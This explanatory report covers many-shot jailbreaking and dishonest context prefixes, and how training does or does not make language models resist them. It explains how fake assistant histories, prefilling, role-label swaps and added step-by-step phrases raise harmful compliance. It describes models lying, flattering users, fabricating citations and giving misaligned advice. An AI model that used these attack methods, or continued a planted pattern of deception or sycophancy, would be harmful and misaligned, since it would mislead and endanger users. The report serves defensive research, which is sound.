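# Training language models against long dishonest context prefixes

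## What is a dishonest context prefix, and why does a trained model continue it?

A large language model writes text one small piece, or token, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token from all the text so far. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train these models further to act as helpful and honest assistants, and in ordinary conversations the models mostly do. They do so less reliably when the conversation already contains many turns in which the assistant lied, flattered the user or made things up. Some models then continue in the same way, even though the models themselves have not changed.

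A dishonest prefix is context before the current question that includes assistant turns containing lies, flattery or fabrications. Researchers have tried to make models resist bad histories, mainly by training them on conversations where a good reply follows bad turns, but also by filtering the text before it reaches the model. They still disagree about whether this training stops a model from learning from the bad examples or only increases the number needed to change its behavior. Few experiments have tested lies directly. Most have used harmful requests, insults or plain mistakes, and results for one kind of bad behavior may not hold for another.

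### The parts of a conversation

The context window is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that the window held about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly the length of a long essay, and that a year later some models could take a million or more. A million-token window has room for hundreds of earlier exchanges.

Special markers divide the text in the context window by chat role. The system role contains the operator's instructions, the user role contains the person's messages, and the assistant role contains the model's replies. Many applications add a role for the output of tools such as a search engine. The model stores nothing between replies, so the application sends the whole transcript again each time. An "earlier assistant turn" is therefore just text labeled as the assistant's, and whoever assembles the transcript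 decides what goes under that label.

A shot is one question-and-answer example in the context. If a prompt shows five film reviews, each labeled "positive" or "negative", and then a sixth, unlabeled review, most models will supply the missing label. This is called in-context learning, in which the model picks up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it responds.

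Training changes the weights, and developers use two main methods to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, somebody supplies a conversation with a good reply, and training makes that reply more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model samples its own replies, a scoring program or a second model rates them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely and the low-scoring ones less likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore penalise a lie only if the model produces it during training.

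### Three invented examples

Suppose a shop has put a phone's product sheet into the context, and the sheet lists a sealed battery and a splash-resistant case. A customer asks whether she can swap the battery herself, and the assistant turn reads "Yes, the back clips off." She asks whether she can swim with the phone, and the assistant turn reads "Yes, down to ten metres." Both answers are lies rather than gaps in knowledge, because the correct information was in the context. She then asks whether the warranty covers a cracked screen. According to the sheet, it does not. An honest reply would tell her so, and a better one would also tell her that the battery is sealed and that she should keep the phone out of the pool.

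A flattering prefix need not contain any false facts. Suppose a user pastes in three clumsy poems, one at a time, and the assistant calls each one extraordinary and its author a natural. The user then pastes in a job application that has two misspelled words and never mentions the job, and asks whether it is ready to send. An honest assistant would say no and explain why. Researchers call this kind of flattery sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is true or useful.

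Fabrication means inventing details that have no source. For example, a student asks for articles on sleep and memory, and in four consecutive turns the assistant gives authors, journals and page numbers for articles that do not exist. The student then asks for one more article, on naps. An honest assistant would say that it has no article it can vouch for, warn that the first four references may be worthless too, and refer the student to a library catalogue.

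A recovery turn is an honest reply of this sort that follows bad turns someone has planted, and that training rewards or teaches the model to imitate. Recovery can be partial. For example, a model can answer the warranty question truthfully but leave the customer believing that her phone is waterproof. An experiment that scores only the last answer will count that as a success.

### How such histories arise

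The most direct way to give a model a dishonest prefix is through a programming interface, where the developer usually writes the whole transcript, including the assistant's side, and can put anything there. A seeded turn is an assistant turn that someone other than the model has put into the history. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) give a harmless example. They first established that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, consistently prefers indie games to blockbusters. They then inserted an assistant turn that argued for blockbusters and had the user ask for one final answer. In the example they print, the model went back to indie games. Prefilling is the wider term for giving a model text as if it had written it and letting it continue. It covers both whole past turns and the opening words of the reply the model is about to give.

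A dishonest prefix can arise without anyone intending an attack. When a company replaces an older model with a newer one in the middle of a long project, the older model's turns, including any flattery of users, stay in the context and are labeled as the newer model's own. Wang and colleagues also point to test software that replays transcripts from other models.

The model can also write the bad history itself, though the evidence here concerns mistakes, not lies. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into the context of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes as the user's suggestion and sometimes as an earlier assistant reply that the user had not corrected. Performance dropped by 38% on mathematics and 40% on coding, and by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five. The researchers planted these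 errors, so strictly speaking they were seeded turns. But for mathematics and coding they mostly used errors the model had made on its own, so the set-up is close to a chat that goes wrong without anyone noticing.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns (2025)* reports the same tendency over much longer runs and calls it self-conditioning, meaning that a model becomes more likely to err after seeing its own past errors. When the experimenters raised the share of errors in the history, accuracy at the hundredth turn fell steadily. Larger models handled long runs better but were no better at handling a history full of errors, at least among models that answer without a separate stage of reasoning.

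Neither experiment tested whether telling one lie makes a model more likely to tell another, as making one arithmetic error makes it more likely to make another. The two cases are similar in that text under the assistant's label makes more text of the same kind more probable.

### How often the history wins

The classic demonstration is *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which named the tactic of filling the context with examples of an assistant misbehaving so that the model continues the pattern. The researchers generated the examples with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions but has not been trained to refuse harmful ones. They shuffled the question-and-answer pairs, formatted them as a dialogue, added the request they wanted answered, and sent it all as a single query. The plain form of the attack required API access, because ChatGPT and Claude.ai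 did not let users insert a made-up dialogue history.

The test of harmful requests used about 2,500 questions in each of four categories. A classifier labeled each reply as a refusal or compliance, and its labels matched hand labels about 98% of the time. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies from Claude 2.0, a 2023 Anthropic model.

| Shots | Deceptive content | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods | Violent or hateful content |
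|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 1.17 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 5.86 | 1.95 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| 32 | 18.36 | 8.20 | 11.72 | 3.91 |
| 64 | 36.72 | 33.20 | 31.25 | 13.67 |
| 128 | 51.17 | 64.45 | 39.84 | 28.91 |
| 205 | 72.66 | 67.58 | 57.42 | 39.06 |

In Anil and colleagues' tests on Claude 2.0, the number of shots the attack needed varied with the type of request. Insults made up more than 50% of replies at around 8 shots and more than 90% at 256, while requests for violent or hateful content still failed more often than not at 205. Their summary, that the attack does not work at all with 5 shots and works consistently with 256, fits the overall trend but is too simple at both ends.

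The 72.66% in the column for deceptive content measures how often refusal broke down when users asked for help deceiving other people. The category comes from the usage policies of AI companies and includes fake reviews, pyramid schemes and disinformation. One sample question asks how to run a campaign that spreads conspiracy theories about a public health crisis, and the harmful reply gives working instructions. That reply is honest with the person who asked, so it would be a mistake to quote the figure as a rate of dishonesty.

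The insult experiment is closer in form to a dishonest prefix. Its 568 questions were innocent, on topics such as Cantonese opera and buying a guitar, and the assistant turns answered them with abuse. As with the lying shop assistant, all the misconduct is on the assistant's side. The same is true of a third set of tests, which used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy and Machiavellianism. Around 128 examples were enough to make each of five models (Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B) give the psychopathic answers almost every time. However, insults are not falsehoods, and a model may have been trained much more heavily against one than the other.

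The examples did not have to match the final request. When Anil and colleagues asked for deceptive content after examples from all the other categories, the attack worked about as well as with matching examples. It failed when every example came from the discrimination category. The model seems to learn the assistant's general behavior from varied examples, but may learn only its behavior on one topic from narrow ones.

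### Spread to unrelated questions

Later work found that even a narrow history can sometimes affect a model's behaviour on unrelated topics. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as reckless medical advice, makes it behave badly on questions unrelated to medicine. *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (Afonin et al., 2026) showed that examples in the prompt can have the same effect without fine-tuning.

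Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested that result on newer models in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* and reported the rate of misaligned answers for each number of examples. Their prompts contained question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant gave risky financial advice, gave reckless advice on extreme sports, or stated common false beliefs as fact. Each set of examples was followed by one of 64 questions from a standard set, many of them about wishes, philosophy or everyday troubles. A second model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. After a prompt containing only bad advice, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended that someone who felt isolated after moving abroad cut off all contact with friends and family back home.

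With eight examples, Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial advice and 32.3% after the sports advice, across ten separately drawn sets. The false-belief examples matter most here, because an assistant that states falsehoods as fact is the closest these experiments come to a lying prefix. Eight of them raised the rate of misaligned answers from zero to about 16%. That rate measures general misalignment, not how often the model went on to say something untrue.

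The number of examples had a surprising effect on Gemini:

| Examples | Misaligned after risky financial advice (%) | Misaligned after false beliefs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.6 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 39.7 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 39.7 | 14.3 |
| 16 | 27.4 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 9.4 | 15.6 |
| 48 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 64 | 7.8 | 12.7 |

Two examples of bad financial advice did more damage than sixty-four, because the model began to refuse as more examples were added. On Claude 2.0, by contrast, the damage rose steadily with the number of examples. Newer models may have learned to treat a long run of reckless advice as an attack. But the sweep used a single set of examples, so the decline could also come from the particular examples in the longer prompts. The false beliefs showed no comparable decline. Although one sweep can't establish this, subtle falsehoods may be less likely than reckless advice to trigger refusals.

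Susceptibility varies widely among the models of 2026. Under similar conditions, xAI's Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after financial advice and 12.5% after false beliefs, compared with 1.6% and 6.2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but with only 32 answers per condition, the tests could easily have missed a true rate of a few percent. The form of the history also matters. When Liu and colleagues put the same sort of advice into genuine earlier assistant turns, with no request to continue it, even Gemini and Grok gave misaligned answers at most 4.8% of the time.

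### Why the examples can outweigh the training

A trained model continues a dishonest prefix partly because language models are built to continue patterns. In the text a model first learns from, a speaker who has lied five times in a row will probably lie a sixth time, so a good predictor has to assign that sixth lie a high probability. Later assistant training makes honest replies much more probable in general, but it leaves in place the mechanism that infers a speaker's character from the text.

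Anil and colleagues found evidence that jailbreaking with many examples relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. As the number of examples grew, models improved on harmless tasks, such as trivia and commonsense questions, along curves with the same mathematical form as those for jailbreaking. Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models also learned faster from the examples, which made them easier to jailbreak. When the researchers replaced the role labels "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words like "banana" and "orange", the model's internal representation of each word drifted, over the first few exchanges, towards that of the role it stood for. The problem is hard to fix because users also rely on in-context learning to show a model the format or style they want, so a model that ignored its context would be safe from dishonest prefixes but much less useful.

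Afonin and colleagues describe the situation as a conflict between safety and following the context. In support, they found that models gave misaligned answers more often when told to prioritize the context. This account fits the wide differences between models, since each developer may have balanced the two goals differently, but it doesn't explain what determines that balance.

Noticing that the earlier turns are wrong may not be enough to stop a model from being influenced by them. *Contextual Drag (2026)* tested models on the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24, with a failed attempt in the context. In cases where the model had explicitly and correctly judged the attempt to be wrong, models in the Nemotron family partly recovered, and some even scored higher than they did without any draft. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, remained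 far below its normal score. These were errors in a puzzle, but they show that a model can correctly judge the history to be wrong and still let it affect the next answer.

A more formal explanation treats the model as if it were weighing evidence about which kind of assistant is speaking. Anil and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Wolf and colleagues (2023) that if a language model performs Bayesian inference over its context, then for any behaviour the model is capable of, some sufficiently long prompt will bring it out. As an invented example, suppose that training has left the odds that the assistant is a liar at 1 to 10,000, and that a liar is four times as likely as an honest assistant to produce each false turn in the history. Each false turn then multiplies the odds by four. After six, the odds are about 0.4 to 1, so the assistant is still more likely to be honest. After seven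 they are about 1.6 to 1, and after ten they are more than 100 to 1.

Real turns are not independent pieces of evidence, and the measured curves have a different shape from this one. But the sketch shows two different effects further training might have. If training cuts the starting odds by a factor of a hundred, to 1 in a million, the tipping point moves from the seventh lie to the tenth, and a patient attacker or a long enough conversation will still reach it. If training instead reduces the factor of four to one, a lie in the history no longer counts as evidence about the next reply, so no number of lies is enough to reach the tipping point.

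## What is the difference between moving the curve's intercept and changing its slope?

Researchers plot the probability of a bad reply against the number of examples in the context, before and after training. A shift of the whole curve indicates that training has lowered the starting odds that the assistant is a liar, while a flatter curve indicates that it has taken away the evidence that each lie carries. The main published curves come from harmful requests, insults, personality quizzes and artificial sequences of symbols, not from lies.

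### The power law

Anil and colleagues track a bad reply by its negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to one particular bad reply, averaged over many questions. A reply with a probability of 50% has an NLL of 0.69 and one with a probability of 1% has an NLL of 4.6, so higher values are safer. The NLL also shows changes that sampling would miss. If the probability of a bad reply rises from one in a billion to one in a million, the NLL falls from 20.7 to 13.8, but a researcher who samples a thousand replies will probably see no bad ones either time.

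On all their harmful tasks, the NLL fell with the number of shots, n, along a power law:

NLL = C · n^(−α) + K

C sets the height of the curve. After one shot, n^(−α) equals 1 for any α, so the NLL is C + K. The exponent α sets how fast the term C·n^(−α) shrinks as shots accumulate. Halving it takes four times as many shots when α = 0.5 and sixteen times as many when α = 0.25. When α = 0, the model learns nothing from the examples. K is the floor that the NLL approaches as the number of shots grows.

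When K is 0, taking logarithms of both sides gives log NLL = log C − α log n. On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line whose height at one shot is log C and whose slope is −α. When K is above 0, the line bends and levels off at K, so over a short range of shots this floor can look like a gentler slope.

Anil and colleagues write in their running text that ordinary alignment training increases the intercept, but in a figure caption they write that it decreases the intercept. Both passages describe the same drop in the chance of a bad reply. Under the running text's convention, which is more natural, a higher intercept means a higher NLL for the bad reply and a safer model. The exponent α is positive even though the line slopes downwards, and a smaller α is safer.

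They also call the intercept the "zero-shot" likelihood, which is a little loose because n^(−α) grows without limit as n goes to zero. Their "bounded power law" variant, C · (1 + n/n₀)^(−α) + K, avoids this. It starts at C + K with an empty context and stays almost flat until n gets near the constant n₀. It fitted answers to psychopathy questions well even with few shots.

### Counting the shots to a danger threshold

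Suppose a developer considers an NLL of 1 dangerous because the model then has about a 37% chance of giving the bad reply. If K is below 1, setting the law equal to 1 and solving for n gives n = (C / (1 − K))^(1/α). The values in this table are invented.

| C | α | K | Shots until the NLL reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 400 |
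| 10 | 0.5 | 1 | never |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | never |

Doubling C multiplies the number of shots needed to cross the threshold by four. Halving α instead squares the number. A floor of 0.5 happens to have the same effect as doubling C, and with a floor of 1 or more the curve never crosses the threshold.

Whether 400 shots is a lot depends on the size of the context window. Anil and colleagues' longest attacks with harmful requests used nearly 70,000 tokens, and if those were the 205-shot prompts, each shot took about 340 tokens. At that length, 400 shots would take about 140,000 tokens and fit in a million-token window, but 10,000 shots would take 3.4 million tokens and would not fit. So a developer who caps the window does not need α to be exactly zero.

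A higher intercept can also be enough in such a case. Raising the line by one unit on a natural logarithmic axis multiplies C by 2.7, which multiplies the number of shots an attacker needs by 7.4 when α is 0.5 and by 55 when α is 0.25. Anil and colleagues concede that this might suffice for a product with a limited context window, but they worry that an attacker can push the line back down by other means. In one test, on requests about illegal or regulated goods, they gave every example and the final question an added phrase promising a step-by-step response, and harmful replies became more frequent at every prompt length. In another, on insults, they swapped the user and assistant labels, translated them, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes moved the intercept substantially, apparently in the attacker's favour, but left the slope about the same.

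### Model size

The larger Claude 2.0 models learn faster in context, so their curves have a larger exponent. Anil and colleagues fitted a separate power law to each of five model sizes, all trained with reinforcement learning. The plot has no label for the behaviour, but its NLL values of roughly 0.1 to 1 are consistent with the yes-or-no personality questions and far too low for whole insulting replies. In the invented example above, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 would cut the number of shots needed from 10,000 to 100 without changing how the model behaves after a single shot.

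This pattern does not hold for every task. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Anil and colleagues found that a law with the same exponent for every model size fitted well, and only the floor changed with size. These models came from an older family, with up to 52 billion parameters, and the same law failed on the psychopathy questions. Larger models may pick up a persona from examples faster than smaller ones do, but not facts or arithmetic, though three datasets are weak evidence for this.

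Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for personas in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Meta's open Llama 3.1 models examples of an assistant answering personality questions as, for instance, a psychopath or a narcissist would. The 70-billion-parameter model began to match the persona after a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. We can't tell from the number of examples alone whether the larger model learned faster or started closer to the persona.

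### A law with a prior and an update

A power law describes the curve but doesn't explain it. Anil and colleagues offer a toy derivation in which one component of the network averages summaries of all the shots. As shots accumulate, this average converges, and the expected success rate approaches its limit with an error proportional to 1/n. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) object that this model predicts levelling off only at high shot counts. Laws that level off at both low and high shot counts fit real language models better, so Arora and colleagues conclude that the toy model must miss the real mechanism.

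Their own law starts from Bayes' theorem. The model assigns a prior probability to each of several "tasks", meaning patterns that the conversation might be following. Each task gives some probability to any possible reply. After every shot, the model multiplies each task's weight by the probability that the task gave to the reply it has just seen, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Its next reply comes from the weighted mixture of tasks.

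With two tasks, misbehaving (1) and behaving well (2), the probability of a bad reply after n bad examples is:

p(n) = [ρ₁ · P₁^(En+1) + ρ₂ · P₂^(En+1)] / [ρ₁ · P₁^(En) + ρ₂ · P₂^(En)]

ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the prior probabilities of the two tasks. P₁ is the probability that a misbehaving assistant gives the bad reply, and P₂ is the probability that a well-behaved one gives it. E is an efficiency coefficient for how much a real shot counts, since some examples are longer or more informative than others. (Arora and colleagues write K for this coefficient, which has nothing to do with the floor K in the power law.) The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, so the law describes average behaviour.

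The formula is easier to read as the odds of misbehaving against behaving well, which start at ρ₁/ρ₂ and change by a factor of (P₁/P₂)^E with each shot. The prior therefore corresponds to the intercept, and this factor corresponds to the slope. The floor corresponds to P₁, because even a model that assigns probability 1 to the misbehaving task gives the bad reply only with probability P₁.

Suppose the prior odds are one in a million and each shot multiplies them by 2. The odds are about even after 20 shots, because 20 doublings multiply them by just over a million. If training lowers the prior odds a thousandfold, to one in a billion, it takes ten more doublings to reach even odds, for a total of about 30 shots. If training instead leaves the prior odds at one in a million and cuts the multiplier to 1.1, it takes about 145 shots.

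### How well the Bayesian law fits

Arora and colleagues first tested the Bayesian law on artificial data. They trained small networks from scratch on sequences of symbols from five random processes, then showed them several examples from one process and measured how well they continued it. They scored each law's fit by dividing the typical error by the average value, so lower is better. When they fitted each law to the whole curve, the scores were practically the same, at 0.0274 for the power law and 0.0279 for the Bayesian law. When they fitted only the first 5% of the curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law did better, at 0.049 against 0.062. But when they fitted the first 10%, the power law did slightly better on average across the five network sizes.

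They also fine-tuned these networks on one of the five processes to suppress the other four, as an artificial version of safety training. With enough data, the fitted prior shifted abruptly towards the favoured process, and larger networks needed more data before it shifted. The fitted probabilities within the suppressed processes also fell, so heavy fine-tuning changed more than the prior. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, disrupted what the networks had learned about all five processes, including the favoured one, and every law fitted worse as that training went on.

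Across seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian law and 0.168 for the power law, a difference that was not statistically significant. Errors varied widely between tasks. For Llama 3.1 8B on psychopathy questions, both laws had errors below 0.02. On a jailbreaking set that Arora and colleagues built from harmful requests, the errors were about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B and above 1 for Gemma 2B, so the typical error for Gemma 2B was larger than the quantity being predicted. Arora and colleagues accept that the data do not prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

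Arora and colleagues' most relevant result for training comes from comparing Llama 3.1 8B Base, the raw text predictor, with Instruct, the version Meta trained further as an assistant. Instruct had lower priors on the harmful requests and on three unpleasant personalities (Machiavellian, narcissistic and psychopathic), but with enough examples both versions assigned the bad task a probability near 1. They concluded that alignment had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour without making it harder to learn from examples.

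Their own appendix complicates that conclusion, because the other fitted parameters differ as well:

| Behaviour | Efficiency E, Base | Efficiency E, Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 |

In Instruct, each shot counted less than half as much on the personality questions and more than twice as much on harmful requests. The multiplier depends on how far apart P₁ and P₂ are as well as on efficiency, so these figures alone do not show whether Instruct learns faster or slower.

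P₁ also changed. On harmful requests it was 0.85 for Base and 0.39 for Instruct, which corresponds to NLL floors of about 0.17 and 0.94. Taken at face value, this would mean that alignment made an unlimited number of examples less effective, which is more than a change of prior. But these fits were loose, and Arora and colleagues scored only the opening words "Here is how", which an Instruct model might avoid for stylistic reasons. The comparison does show that this alignment training did not stop the examples from working, but the claim that it changed only the prior is harder to defend.

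### Whether a weaker start multiplies the shots or adds to them

The two laws predict different amounts of protection from a better starting point. Under the power law with K at 0, raising C by some factor multiplies the number of shots needed, while under the Bayesian law, dividing the prior odds by some factor adds a fixed number of shots. We can compare them on one scale by starting both from the same NLL and setting α to 0.5 in the power law and the multiplier to 2 in the Bayesian law.

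| Starting NLL | Chance of the bad reply at the start | Shots, power law | Shots, Bayesian law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 100 | 14 |
| 20 | 1 in 490 million | 400 | 29 |
| 30 | 1 in 11 trillion | 900 | 43 |

In each row, the bad reply starts out 22,000 times rarer than in the row above. Under the Bayesian law, each improvement adds about 14 to the number of shots needed to elicit the bad reply. Under the power law, the first improvement adds 300 and the second adds 500. A developer who believes the power law has much more reason to keep raising the intercept.

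*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour, and the required length grows as the Bayesian law predicts. The paper treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component. Let w be the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt, and let β be the least evidence, in natural-log units, that each further sentence of bad text supplies on average. Then some prompt of (1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4) sentences will bring the model's expected behaviour score within ε of a fixed bad level, which the ill-behaved component's score never exceeds. Since w appears only inside a logarithm, making it a thousand times smaller adds just 6.9/β sentences. For Llama models and two behaviours, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, the paper estimates β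 at between 5 and 20, so the extra protection would be less than two sentences. The estimates use a model fine-tuned to misbehave as a stand-in for the bad component, which nobody can extract directly.

Another of their theorems concerns real conversations, where the model writes its own replies. Its early replies are probably good, and each is evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more bad text to reach the same point. Someone who writes the whole history, including the assistant's turns, doesn't need the extra text.

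The two laws differ mainly in whether the hundredth lie counts as much evidence as the first. The simple Bayesian law assumes that it does. Bigelow and colleagues drop that assumption and write the log odds of the bad persona after N shots as b + γ · N^(1−d), where b is the log of the prior odds, γ is the strength of the evidence, and d, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly further shots come to add less evidence. They write α for d. This report uses d because the power law also has an α, and a larger α there means a faster fall in the NLL, whereas a larger d means slower learning.

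The discount comes from *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), which derives it for learning during training. If the model's loss on the nth example shrinks as n^(−d), the evidence each example adds shrinks at the same rate, and the total evidence after N examples grows as N^(1−d) instead of N.

The odds become even at N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−d)). When d is 0, this is the Bayesian law, and a lower prior only adds shots. When d is 0.5, the number of shots grows with the square of the starting log odds, so doubling the log odds quadruples the shots and tripling them multiplies the shots by nine, as in the power-law column of the table. A Bayesian model with discounted evidence can therefore benefit as much from a better starting point as the power law predicts.

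Bigelow and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas and up to 128 shots. They also varied the starting point through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. In their formula, steering adds a constant to the log odds and leaves the evidence term unchanged. Steering towards the persona reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased that number. Predictions for conditions left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 on average with the measured probabilities. This is good evidence that a pure change of starting point is possible and that its effect on the tipping point is predictable. It is weaker evidence about very long contexts, because the conditions left out were steering strengths, not the longest prompts. Very strong steering also broke the pattern, pushing the answers towards chance.

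*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) applies the same crossover formula to models that infer a graph's structure from their context. It also proposes that more complex hypotheses start with lower priors. The proposal concerns graphs, but if it also held for behaviour, a model would need more examples to learn to lie only about warranties than to learn to lie about everything.

Training could also lower the starting point but speed up learning. Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be five times larger for a model trained with reinforcement learning than for a raw pretrained model, on both behaviours they tested. They conjecture that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, so each bad sentence is stronger evidence. In the earlier arithmetic, suppose training lowers the prior odds from one in a million to one in a billion, but makes each shot carry five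 times as much evidence on the logarithmic scale. The model would look a thousand times safer in a test with an empty context, but the multiplier would rise from 2 to 32, and the odds would be even after 6 shots instead of 20.

### What the NLL misses

The yes-or-no personality tests have only two sensible answers, so the probability of one of them is nearly enough to predict what the model will do. This is not true of longer replies. Anil and colleagues add up the NLL of every token in the answer, and their totals for harmful requests run from about 400 to 560. An NLL of 400 means a probability of less than one in 10^170, yet Claude 2.0 complied with 37% of the requests for deceptive content at 64 shots. This is possible because a harmful answer can take an enormous number of forms, and the NLL measures the probability of only one. A danger threshold of 1 is therefore meaningful for a one-word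 answer but not for a paragraph.

The same gap can mislead anyone who tests for lies. Suppose researchers track the NLL of the lying shop assistant's claim that the phone can go "down to ten metres" through training. The NLL might rise because the model has started to tell the truth or because it now prefers to say that the phone is fully waterproof, and both would look like progress on the plot.

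Averaging NLL across questions can also hide failures. If a model gives the bad answer 90% of the time on one question and once in 10,000 tries on another, the average NLL is 4.7, which would correspond to a probability of about 1%, but the average rate of bad answers is 45%. A few questions on which the bad answer is very unlikely can raise the mean NLL a lot while the model keeps failing on the rest.

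The NLL can also shift when the model's willingness to misbehave has not changed. Sampling temperature controls how evenly probability is spread across tokens, and lowering it concentrates probability on the most likely ones. Reinforcement learning is known to have a similar effect, so a higher NLL after training might only mean that the model now puts more probability on its most likely tokens. Anil and colleagues checked this on insults by measuring Claude 2.0 at six temperatures from 0.7 to 1.9. Raising the temperature lowered the intercept, with the largest drop at 1.3, but by much less than reinforcement learning had raised it, so temperature explains only a small part of that rise, at least for insults.

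To measure dishonesty, researchers have to sample whole replies and compare them with what the model had reason to believe, as with the product sheet in the shop example. Even a perfect measure of how probable a false sentence is would not be enough, because a model can repeat a falsehood it believes, and it can mislead a customer with sentences that are all true. Researchers can then plot the rate of dishonest replies against the number of lies in the history and test whether it follows the power-law or Bayesian curve.

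## What did the first training experiments on seeded conversations change?

Anil and colleagues tracked the intercept and the exponent through three kinds of training: the ordinary training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, supervised fine-tuning on conversations with seeded bad turns, and reinforcement learning on such conversations. Each time, the intercept rose and the exponent stayed about the same. They measured insults, harmful answers and help with deceiving other people, but not lies told to the user.

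### Ordinary alignment training

Anil and colleagues tested whether more of the usual training would be enough to protect models against many-shot attacks. This training encouraged helpful, harmless and honest replies and included no deliberate many-shot attacks. They plotted results for insults at five stages of supervised fine-tuning and five stages of reinforcement learning, and for requests for help with deception at three stages of reinforcement learning.

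The measurements take little compute because a model assigns a probability to every answer in a prompt, using only the text before that answer. One prompt with 30 shots therefore gives 30 measurements at different lengths. The questions are largely the same at every length, so a falling curve is unlikely to come from easier questions at longer lengths.

As training went on, the curves rose but stayed roughly parallel. Reinforcement learning seems to have raised them more than supervised training did. The NLL of an insulting reply runs from about 100 to 120 in the supervised plot and from about 100 to 160 in the reinforcement learning plot. Because the axes are logarithmic, parallel curves mean that each doubling of the number of insults in the history still cut the NLL by the same percentage. The trained model was less likely to insult anyone at the start, but it learned to insult from examples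 just as fast.

A change in effective temperature would also raise the curve without changing its slope, because the NLL of every unlikely reply would grow by roughly the same factor. This effect explained only a small part of the rise in Anil and colleagues' temperature test. That test covered ordinary training on insults, so its result does not directly apply to training on seeded conversations.

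### Supervised fine-tuning on seeded conversations

Ordinary training may contain too few conversations in which the assistant has already misbehaved. Anil and colleagues built a dataset that included such conversations. Each conversation had 1 to 10 question-and-answer examples, followed by a final question and a good reply. The example questions and the final question could each be harmless or harmful, and the example answers could be good or harmful, which makes eight combinations. The four combinations with harmful example answers trained the model to imitate a recovery turn, while the other four trained it to keep behaving well after a good history.

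The questions and good answers came from datasets built for preference models, which score replies. A helpful-only model wrote the harmful answers. Anil and colleagues did not publish the data, the code or the number of conversations, but they plotted curves after 134, 268, 536 and 1,073 million tokens of training. If a shot took about 340 tokens, as in their longest attacks, 1,073 million tokens would be roughly half a million conversations, counting any repeats.

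They then tested the model on prompts with up to 30 shots, three times as many as in the longest training prompts. The final question was always the same kind as the example questions.

| Questions | Example answers | Reply measured | Curve after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Good | Good | Flat |
| Harmful | Good | Good | Flat |
| Harmless | Harmful | Harmful | Higher intercept, similar slope |
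| Harmful | Harmful | Harmful | Higher intercept, similar slope |

The third row is closest to a dishonest prefix, because only the assistant misbehaves. However, Anil and colleagues describe the assistant's answers only as harmful, so it is unclear whether any were false.

The two flat curves act as a control, showing that the method can detect a slope of zero. With enough fine-tuning, good examples no longer made a good reply more likely, because the model had learned to give such replies without them. Those replies were already about as likely as they could be, so the flat curves don't show that the model had become immune to its context. A harmful reply with an NLL of around 300 could still become much more likely, and harmful examples continued to increase its likelihood.

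This is a little surprising, since a good reply came next in the training data whatever the earlier answers were like. A perfect learner would have stopped treating those answers as evidence about the next reply, at least up to 10 shots.

One possible reason, which Anil and colleagues do not test, is that supervised fine-tuning barely penalizes rare failures. It trains the model to lower the NLL of the good reply. If a model misbehaves 1% of the time after a given history, eliminating those failures would lower that NLL by only about 0.01. The good replies to harmful questions had NLLs of around 100, nearly all of it due to the many ways of wording a refusal. The model can therefore lower the NLL much more by matching the wording than by ignoring the bad examples.

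### Reinforcement learning on the same attacks

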